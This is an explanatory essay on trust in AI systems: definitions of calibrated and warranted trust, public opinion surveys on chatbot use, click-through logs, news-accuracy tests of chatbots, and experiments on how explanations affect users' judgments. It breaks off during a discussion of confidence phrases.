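# Trust in AI systems: what earns it, what misleads it, and what transparency does to it

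## What does it mean to trust an AI system well?

Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study trust in AI ask when people depend on the output of AI systems and whether they are right to. In the 1980s, researchers found that users of computer-based decision aids tended to follow the aids' advice even when it was clearly wrong (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). Operators have also trusted control systems too little, which contributed to several accidents, including a train accident in Baltimore. A much-cited 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularised the terms misuse, for depending on a machine too much, and disuse, for depending on it too little.

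Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease is in much the same position as those operators. They can seldom check the answer when they need it, so they judge it on other grounds, such as how it reads, what they have heard about the system, or what its developer has disclosed. Trusting well in that position means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, which much of the research on trust does not measure.

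### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most definitions come from research on trust between people. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, with limited means of monitoring or controlling that party. They distinguished trust from the qualities that make someone trustworthy, which they listed as ability, benevolence and integrity. John Lee and Katrina See applied the idea to machines in a 2004 article on automation. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude differs from a willingness to be vulnerable, because a person can think well of a system and still decline to depend on it.

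Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when it could be wrong and its mistakes would harm them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) treats this risk as a prerequisite for trust. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score trusts it only if she understands that the score may be wrong and that a default would hurt her. If nothing can go wrong, or the user already knows the answer, trust is not involved.

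Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves a user's trust, mainly how reliable it is at the task. It is a property of the system, and it varies with the task. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with rare features. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI should first state the "contract", meaning what the user expects the system to do.

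Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person says or feels about it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who delegates the job of computing predictions to a medical AI and relies on it by accepting them. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. A clerk whose employer requires her to enter the system's score relies on that score even if she thinks it is worthless. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output.

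Researchers use "trust" in different senses. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability and uncertainty, because reliance is what an experimenter can observe. A finding about "trust" may therefore concern an opinion in one study and a decision with money at stake in another.

### Why more trust is not the goal

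Governments and companies often speak of a public "trust deficit" in AI, as though the solution were to increase trust. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, argue that for medical AI this approach is ineffective at best and may be inappropriate. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general case against it in her 2002 Reith Lectures, which dealt with trust in people and institutions and were later excerpted by the Trust & Technology Initiative (2018), a Cambridge research network. She argued that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that they wouldn't need it if they had proof. But if trust always goes beyond the guarantees, some of it will be misplaced, so people have to place it with care.

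In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example was the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. Her own aim was for people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. The argument applies to AI systems as well as people, because it requires only that the trustee sometimes fails and that the truster loses something as a result.

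Lee and See expressed the same idea in engineering terms, calling trust calibrated when it matches the automation's actual capabilities. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user with calibrated trust behaves, overall, as if it were right about 80% of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both, so the user may well be safe. But the user would trust the program just as much if the developer put a worse model behind the same screen, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates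 how much of it was warranted. They cite an experiment in which even data scientists proved prone to unwarranted trust, and a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

This test still concerns the model as a whole, but a user has to judge one answer at a time. In another of their examples, which is closer to the user's problem, a model is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. Then someone discovers that it does well on one group of loan applicants and badly on another. The model's accuracy has not changed, but a user who knows this pattern can now accept the results for the first group and ignore the rest. That user has gained discrimination, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones case by case.

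### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the term to the technology itself as well as the people behind it. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. He argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive in the trustee. On affective accounts of trust, that motive is goodwill towards the person who trusts, which an AI cannot have because nothing matters to it. On normative accounts, the trustee acts from a commitment and can be blamed for breaking it, but an AI is not a fit subject of blame.

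That leaves the rational account, which defines trust as predicting, after weighing the evidence, that the other party will do as expected. AI easily meets this definition, but Ryan denies that the definition describes trust. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they do not trust him. If he lapsed, they would feel disappointed, as people do when a lift breaks, rather than betrayed.

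His conclusion depends heavily on that last step. A reader who thinks that a sober prediction, with something at stake, is already a kind of trust has no reason to accept his conclusion. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that professionals routinely trust one another on evidence of competence, with little thought of goodwill, while a small child trusts a parent without weighing any evidence. No single account covers both kinds of trust. If philosophers cannot agree on what trust between people is, it is unclear why any one account should decide what people may say about machines.

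Ryan's practical argument is harder to dismiss. If people speak of trusting the AI, then when it fails, the AI seems to have let them down, and they overlook the company that built it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of both camps, reports the same worry from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who expects malicious actors to blame a system's "autonomy" for harms they caused. It also reports a concern in medicine that talk of trusting AI could devalue what patients expect of a doctor beyond accuracy.

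The defenders of trust in AI answer in quite different ways, and Durán and Pozzi find a difficulty in each:

- Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal agency to AI systems, by analogy with the "Berlin key", which cannot leave the lock until the door is locked and so plays a part in getting people to lock up. Agency this thin may not carry any responsibility.
- Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who hands some discretion to an AI has moral expectations of it, but that its makers bear the obligation. It is then hard to say whether the doctor trusts the AI or the makers.
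- Margit Sutrop says outright that people trust the makers. Yet systems that learn may behave in ways their makers could not foresee.
- Ferrario and colleagues, in work from 2020 and 2021, proposed that reliance turns into trust once the user stops monitoring the system. Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should need constant monitoring in the first place.

In his newer article, in the 2026 volume of *Minds and Machines*, Ferrario avoids this last objection by making reliance the basic relation and trust a property that every case of reliance has to some degree. The degree is higher the less a person monitors the system and the more they expect to gain from relying on it. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to read X-rays. Bob accepts its correct readings and overrules its mistakes, as his colleagues do, but he also pores over the documentation, interrupts other doctors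 for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but Bob trusts it less and spends more time as a result.

This account drops the moral content that Ryan thinks essential, and Ferrario concedes that some scholars will never accept that. Nor has anyone yet tested its quantitative side systematically. But it does show that the dispute is limited. All parties accept that people rely on AI systems and can do so well or badly, and Durán and Pozzi note that every defence of trust in AI presupposes some reliability in the system. The outcome of the dispute may well affect who should be held responsible for a system's wrong answers, but it does not affect whether a user can tell them from right ones.

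### What people say, whether they agree, and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust in three ways. They ask people about it, typically with a rating scale or a questionnaire. They count how often people's answers agree with the system's. Or they watch whether people act on its output when something such as money is at stake, for example by following its advice or letting it decide. Ferrario calls the resulting mix of one-item scales, ad hoc questionnaires and behavioural tests discouraging, and the measures sometimes give different results. In a 1994 experiment described by Mehrotra and colleagues, information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

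Asking people whether they trust a system is the easiest way to measure trust, but also the easiest to get wrong. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking this about a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because a mistake has no bad consequences. They judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER, a collection for research on explaining language models, involve both enough effort and high enough stakes for the question of trust to be meaningful.

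Agreement with an AI system is a flawed measure of trust because people may have already reached the same answer on their own. If a person alone gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a system gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on 62% of the questions even if the person never sees the system's answers. Both will be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%. To measure the system's influence, an experimenter has to record the person's answers before and after the advice and count the changes.

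Actions are closer to what matters, but people may rely on AI or avoid it for reasons unconnected with its accuracy. In an experiment by Hüholt and Szech, reviewed by Irlenbusch, participants facing moral choices with real donations at stake delegated them to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shift responsibility. Other motives make people rely on AI less. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that feedback on an AI's performance increased reliance on it but seldom removed the wish to stay in control. Allen and Choudhury found more resistance to an algorithm among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. An observer who saw only the choices might mistake delegation for confidence in the AI's accuracy and the experienced workers' resistance for doubt about it. The older debate over whether people shun algorithms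 ("algorithm aversion") or prefer them ("algorithm appreciation") is partly about such ambiguous behaviour.

All three measures also fail to show whether people trusted the right answers unless the researcher knows which answers were right and scores each decision against them.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. User A accepts everything. User B has heard that the system is right 80% of the time, and so accepts 80 answers at random. User C also accepts 80, of which 76 are right and 4 are wrong. A user judges an answer correctly by accepting it when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The figures for B are averages over random picks.

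| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers judged correctly | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 20% |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 | 20% |
| C | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 | 5% |

B's trust is calibrated overall, since it matches the system's reliability exactly, but it doesn't help B tell right answers from wrong ones. B accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, while C accepts 95% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones. Lee and See used a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. C's trust has resolution and B's has none. Yet a study that counted acceptances would find no difference between B and C, and a questionnaire might not either, since both could truthfully report that they trust the system about 80% of the time.

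The comparison between A and B is harder to reconcile with the view that calibration is enough. A trusts the system too much but still judges 12 more answers correctly than B. When a system is usually right, a user who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones judges more of them correctly by accepting more.

The count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A's mistakes then do 20*k* units of harm, B's do 16*k* + 16, and those of a user who rejects everything do 80. Of these three, A does the least harm if *k* is below 4, and the user who rejects everything does the least if *k* is above 4. B never does less harm than both of the others. C's mistakes do 4*k* + 4 units of harm, a quarter of B's total at any value of *k*.

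False trust also needs a second figure alongside it, because it measures overreliance but not underreliance. A user who accepted only one answer, which happened to be right, would have a false trust of zero despite rejecting 79 correct answers.

### What a developer can disclose

The obvious way to turn an A or a B into a C is to tell users more. Irlenbusch sorts what they might learn into four forms of transparency and rightly judges each by whether it helps users' trust match the system's trustworthiness, regardless of whether trust rises or falls. His review is selective, and many of its studies are laboratory or online experiments whose results may not carry over to ordinary use, but his classification does not depend on those results.

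Knowing that AI was involved in producing something may matter a good deal to people's sense of fairness or authenticity, but they can infer little about its quality from that. In a study by Leib and colleagues, people who knew that an AI had written advice encouraging dishonesty followed it about as much as people who didn't know.

Process information explains how the system reached its output. Schmidt and colleagues gave people help with classifying film reviews, and found that highlighted keywords or confidence scores could lower trust when the model's logic looked odd to people. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning fits the user's prior idea of good reasoning. An explanation therefore cannot give warranted trust to a layperson who has no such idea, however simple the model. Even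 a clear explanation does not establish that the output is correct, as Durán and Pozzi observe of a program that shows it classified a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and wider than six millimetres.

Performance information covers how often the system is right, preferably compared with the alternatives. In forecasting tasks that Filiz and colleagues ran, people became less averse to the algorithm as experience and feedback showed them how well it did. Durán and Pozzi discuss computational reliabilism, which treats this kind of evidence as the main ground for relying on AI. On this view, testing, established methods and scientific scrutiny can justify belief in an output without anyone examining the system's inner workings. They also raise the standard worry that a system with an excellent record in cancer diagnosis may misdiagnose a sick patient as healthy and still count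 as reliable. An overall accuracy figure gives users what B had, but to help them do what C did, it has to be broken down by the kinds of question the system gets right and wrong.

Irlenbusch uses the term "interface information" for the cues in voice, timing and manner from which people form impressions. Xu and colleagues found that a voice chatbot on a truck-sharing platform got fewer responses from drivers when it disclosed that it was an AI, and that human-sounding filler noises reduced this effect. The fillers gave drivers no evidence that the chatbot was any good. Of the four forms, interface information is the most likely to produce unwarranted trust, as in the polished-screen example.

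A confidence indicator is a label, number or phrase that shows the user how confident the system is in one answer. It can fit two categories in the scheme. Irlenbusch discusses confidence scores under process information, but a score that tracks accuracy is also performance information about a single case, which is what a user needs for discrimination.

A fifth form, not on Irlenbusch's list, is the general warning, the fixed notice in many chatbots that the system can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which ones are wrong. Suppose it persuaded user A to behave like user B. A would accept 16 wrong answers instead of 20, but false trust would stay at 20%, and the number of answers judged correctly would fall from 80 to 68. The notice would do better only if it made people check answers, not just accept fewer of them.

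## How much do people trust AI, by what they say and what they do?

In 2026, 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 20% of people in a worldwide survey trusted news from chatbots, and 75% of people in nine countries who had asked an AI factual questions trusted its answers. Any of these figures could be reported as "trust in AI". They differ so much partly because pollsters asked about different things, and partly because some polls included people who never use AI.

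Opinion surveys can show how many people depend on AI, what those people think of it and what they say they do to check it, but they cannot distinguish user B from user C. Logs of clicks and conversations show some of what people actually do.

### How many people use AI

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The 2024 survey instead asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Neither difference is likely to have exaggerated the growth, because people who have never heard of chatbots seldom use one, and "ever used" includes anyone who tried one once and gave up.

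Other pollsters report different levels of use. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a survey in May 2026. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford put weekly use in the US at 49% a few months later. The three figures are hard to reconcile, and differences in sampling and wording probably explain much of the gap. But all three organisations found rapid growth, so the trend is more certain than the level of use.

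Many people also come across AI without choosing to, because search engines now place AI summaries among the results. In August 2026, 59% of Americans said they saw such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may notice them more.

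Much of the detailed research on trust concerns news, a minor use of chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that by August, 15% got news from them at least sometimes and 65% never did. Findings about news may not apply to medical advice, where a mistake can do the user much more harm.

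### Trust in the answers

The Reuters Institute surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries for its 2026 *Digital News Report* (iMEdD Lab, 2026). According to the report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), 20% of people trust news from chatbots. The share is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. By comparison, 37% of people trust most news most of the time.

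"Users" here must mean people who get news from chatbots, about a tenth of the sample, because a tenth at 44% and nine tenths at 17% average 20%. If it meant everyone who uses a chatbot for anything, the average would be much higher. The 20% therefore mostly reflects the opinion of people with little or no experience getting news from chatbots.

If 20% of people say they trust AI, the other 80% do not necessarily distrust it. Many have no clear view on whether AI output is trustworthy, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, which describes a survey he ran with two colleagues for the Reuters Institute. The full study, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries, mostly rich ones. Most users trusted what AI told them, whether they had asked it factual questions (75%), wanted advice (76%) or were looking for news (72%). Few said they distrusted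 it.

The gap between 72% and 44% is odd, since both figures describe people who get news from AI and both come from the same institute in the same year. If anything, the choice of countries should have lowered the 72%, because people in rich countries tend to trust AI less. The gap may exist because people think better of the answers they have received themselves than of "news from AI chatbots" in general. Measuring trust only among users also makes AI look more trusted than it is, because it leaves out everyone who tried a chatbot, found it unreliable and stopped.

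People trust AI answers less when they come across them without asking. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in the summer of 2025. Of those who had encountered AI answers in search results, 50% trusted them, and many of the rest were neutral. The survey also asked about trust in AI brands. ChatGPT scored highest at 29%, ahead of Gemini at 18%. Most brands scored below 10%, largely because few people had heard of them, so the scores partly reflect how well known each brand is.

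### Trust in companies, and hopes for society

People may trust an AI's answer without trusting the company behind it. About six in ten Americans told Pew that they were not confident in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup. These views are partly political, and changes in chatbots' accuracy probably don't explain the difference between the parties. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier.

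People are most negative about AI when asked about its effect on society. Pew asked Americans about that effect over the next 20 years, and 40% expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. They were a little more hopeful about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's effect today negative and 10% called it positive. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

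| What people judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers to factual questions | People in nine countries who use AI for this, 2026 | 75% trust them |
| AI answers in search results | People in six countries who had seen them, 2025 | 50% trust them |
| News from chatbots | People in the 2026 *Digital News Report*, users or not | 20% trust it |
| Businesses' use of AI | US adults, 2026 | 27% trust them to use it responsibly |
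| AI's effect on society over 20 years | US adults, 2026 | 16% positive, 40% negative |

People can think AI is bad for society and still think well of its answers. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Bentley-Gallup poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and an accurate AI threatens more jobs than an unreliable one. Pew also found that 28% of all adults said chatbots helped how informed they were, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, that means nearly six in ten users felt better informed and one in ten felt worse informed.

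Hopes and fears for society also don't follow use over time. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who used ChatGPT grew from 18% to 44%. On balance, experience with chatbots seems to have neither reassured the public nor alarmed it further. The Bentley-Gallup series, by contrast, shows two years of improving attitudes and then a reversal in 2026, when nearly four in ten said AI did more harm than good, up from 31%. Both series may be accurate, because weighing harm against good differs from weighing concern against excitement.

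### Differences by country and age

Pollsters find much larger differences between countries than between years. In a comparison of more than 30 countries in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), people in Indonesia and China were among the most favourable to AI, and people in Japan were among the least. In a second comparison, India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic rank low on both. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

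Trust in AI answers is especially low in Britain, at 6%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Britain was also the only one of the six countries in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

Differences this large cannot mainly be responses to how good the systems are, because people in Britain and India use many of the same chatbots. The models work better in some languages than in others, but that would hardly explain why speakers of English, the language that developers serve best, trust them so little. Much of the trust therefore seems to be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense and to come from something other than the systems' quality, such as the press, the local economy or general confidence in institutions.

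Differences between kinds of trust are clearest by age, and a single score for "trust in AI" would hide them. Young adults use AI the most. In Pew's survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share of older people. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, younger people were also slightly more inclined to trust AI search answers and more often reported clicking on the sources. Yet 48% of Americans under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

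Knowledge of AI may also affect how much people trust it. In their 2026 survey, Simon and his colleagues tested people with true-or-false items about AI. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary in a researcher's online notes, among people equally aware of AI tools, those with higher scores used and trusted AI slightly less because they knew more about its limitations. That could be a healthy sign, but only if they were rejecting wrong answers in particular.

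### Two click-through figures

AI answers often link to their sources, and opening a link is the easiest check a user can make. Accounts of the 2026 *Digital News Report* differ on how often people do this. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reported that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news source, while iMEdD Lab put the share at 4%.

The 4% and 42% figures are both correct. The Reuters Institute explains that the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 countries, including people who never get news from a chatbot. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of those users say they click through regularly, which is 3.8% of all respondents. The national figures are also consistent. In South Korea, 56% of users say they click through regularly, which comes to 8% of all respondents if about 14% of South Koreans get news this way.

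The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 44% of active users who trust AI news beside the 4% who regularly click through, though the two percentages have different bases. This gives the false impression that hardly any of the trusting users ever check. Among active users, the figures are 44% and 42%. The surveys do not show how much these two groups overlap.

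The 4% is also a poor guide to whether chatbot users check less than other people. The corresponding figures are 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, but many more people get news from those sources. If half of all respondents found news through search, for example, the 19% would be 38% of search users, slightly below the rate for chatbots.

Chatbot users who click also have somewhat different reasons. The most common is wanting more detail, but fewer of them give this reason (51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users), and more want to verify the news or find out about its source. These users follow the news closely, though, and may well be more careful than most. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower rate of clicking from a British Ipsos study, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they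 clicked through to links. Ipsos did the study for an association of online publishers, who lose money when readers don't click.

### What logs show

All those figures depend on what people remember, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may give the answer that sounds responsible. Judging by browsing logs, many seem to. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 Americans who had agreed to let Pew record it. When a search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

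In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1%, because it is a share of people rather than visits. But if a third of people clicked even a quarter of the time, and saw as many summaries as everyone else, they alone would produce clicks in about 8% of visits. Either many respondents overstated their clicking, or they describe fairly infrequent clicking as "often".

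Clicking a link is only a rough sign that someone is checking an answer. They may open the link to read more, or check the answer without it by searching again, asking a colleague or drawing on what they know. Someone who looked up the date of a public holiday may not need to check at all.

Conversation logs come closer to showing doubt, because users sometimes express it to the chatbot. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined nearly 10,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In most of them, users built on earlier replies and refined their requests. But users were roughly three to five percentage points less likely to check facts, question the reasoning or point out missing context when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program.

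The drop in checking could be another case of people trusting a document because it looks complete. But users can also test a program by running it, which Anthropic's log would not record. People who ask for a program also differ from people who ask about history, and they were not randomly assigned to those tasks. The drop deserves attention, but it does not show that the appearance of the work caused it.

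Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users said that they at least sometimes felt lazy, or felt they were cutting corners, when they used AI, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. People tend to hide habits they are ashamed of, so these figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

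### Is the trust warranted?

Judging whether people trust AI too much requires knowing how often it is wrong. The largest test of chatbots on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

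If "wrong" means seriously inaccurate, a reader who accepted every answer would have had a false trust of 20%, the same as user A. If it means having any significant problem, the figure would be 45%. The 20% figure is the fairer measure of whether the reader ends up with a false belief, but bad sourcing is also harmful because it undermines the check that a careful reader would make.

Although 72% of users trust AI's news answers and 80% of answers have no major inaccuracy, these figures don't show that trust is about right or a little low, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. The trusting users trust too much if they believe everything they read, but their trust is well calibrated if each of them expects about one answer in five to be seriously wrong. Pollsters could find out which is true by asking people how many answers in ten they expect to be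 right, rather than whether they trust the answers.

Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots notice inaccurate information at least sometimes. At the error rate in the broadcasters' test, someone who read ten answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one major inaccuracy, so some of the other 43% may be missing errors. Others may have read very few answers, since more than half of the people who get news from chatbots do so only rarely.

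The test is a limited guide to how chatbots perform in 2026. The journalists collected the answers in mid-2025 from the free versions of the chatbots, and developers have since replaced those models. Error rates may be lower now, and those for other subjects may differ a good deal from those for news, where the facts change daily. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for the public's attention. Still, the broadcasters found problems in every language and country they tested, which is another reason to doubt that national differences in trust reflect the quality of the answers.

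When 20% of answers are wrong, as in the hundred answers, people who trust no AI answers do better than people who trust them all only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as missing a right one. That may well be true for someone who has a good newspaper and so loses little by ignoring the chatbot.

### Why use rises while stated trust stays low

Much of the apparent conflict between low trust and growing use comes from comparing figures about different people. Nielsen, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's reports, observes that much of the public is undecided or distrustful, while people who use AI systems tend to trust them. Average trust across the population can therefore stay low for years while use grows. Suppose the share of people who get news from chatbots doubled from 10% to 20%, while 44% of users and 17% of non-users continued to trust them. Overall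 trust would rise only from about 20% to 22%.

It is less clear why some people take up AI and others do not. A chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* argues that trust plays an important part. Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also have more people who use them for it, and individuals who trust them are several times more likely to use them. But people could also come to trust chatbots by using them. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they took up AI.

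Five months later, Simon comes close to the opposite view, that trust is not the main reason people use AI. Asked for their reasons, 64% of users chose faster and easier answers, 56% liked being able to interact in ordinary language, and 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. The remaining users may still have thought AI reliable, since someone who considered it only as reliable as a search engine would not have chosen that last reason. The two positions are compatible if people need a modest amount of trust to start using a chatbot and then keep using it for the convenience.

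Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots, but more stay away because they aren't interested. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

Search summaries increase people's exposure to AI without requiring trust, since they appear whether people want them or not. This helps explain why so many people who doubt AI read its answers every week. It doesn't explain the growth of ChatGPT and its rivals, which people have to open themselves.

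Reeves proposes that people know AI answers are not fully reliable but accept them as "good enough" because they are quick and plausible. His publishers have an interest in the claim, but it fits the surveys better than the idea that users are simply fooled. Most Americans who get news from chatbots have noticed errors, and they still use the chatbots. If Reeves is right, people should take more care when more is at stake. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, many respondents said they treat an AI answer as a first pass and check it against other sources when it concerns health or politics. But these are again self-reports, and people would be inclined to exaggerate this sort of precaution.

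## What makes people believe or doubt an answer?

Someone who doesn't open an answer's sources still has to decide whether to believe it. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argued in 2010 that people judge what a human speaker tells them mainly by how reliable the speaker seems and how plausible the claim is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly with a chatbot. Users see the response but not the reasoning or intention behind it, and they often ask because they don't know the subject, which makes it hard for them to judge what is plausible.

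Readers fall back on surface cues, such as an answer's length, confident wording or friendly manner. A cue is evidence only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, 80 were right and 20 wrong. If half of each group are long, a reader who accepts only long answers accepts 40 right and 10 wrong, and false trust stays at 20%. If half of the right answers but only a quarter of the wrong ones are long, the reader accepts 40 right and 5 wrong, and false trust falls to 11%.

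### Explanations, and how long they are

When a language model picks one of four options, it assigns a probability to each. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, and it contains some information about whether the answer is right. Users don't normally see this number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

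In one study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

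Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the exam questions. That finding deserves some caution because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and readers used to a better chatbot would naturally have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain the readers' 59%, because that measure doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

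The way the models produced the explanations probably helps explain it. For the exam questions, the researchers first obtained the model's answer and then prompted the model again to explain it, so the explanation supported the chosen option whether or not that option was correct. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary use, when a model writes its answer first and then produces text that fits it.

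In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined one of three phrases ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers gave much lower estimates when the phrase was "not sure", and higher ones when the explanation was longer. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same random-pair measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the phrase alone, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

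Both scores are below the 59% from the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence, and readers relied on those labels.

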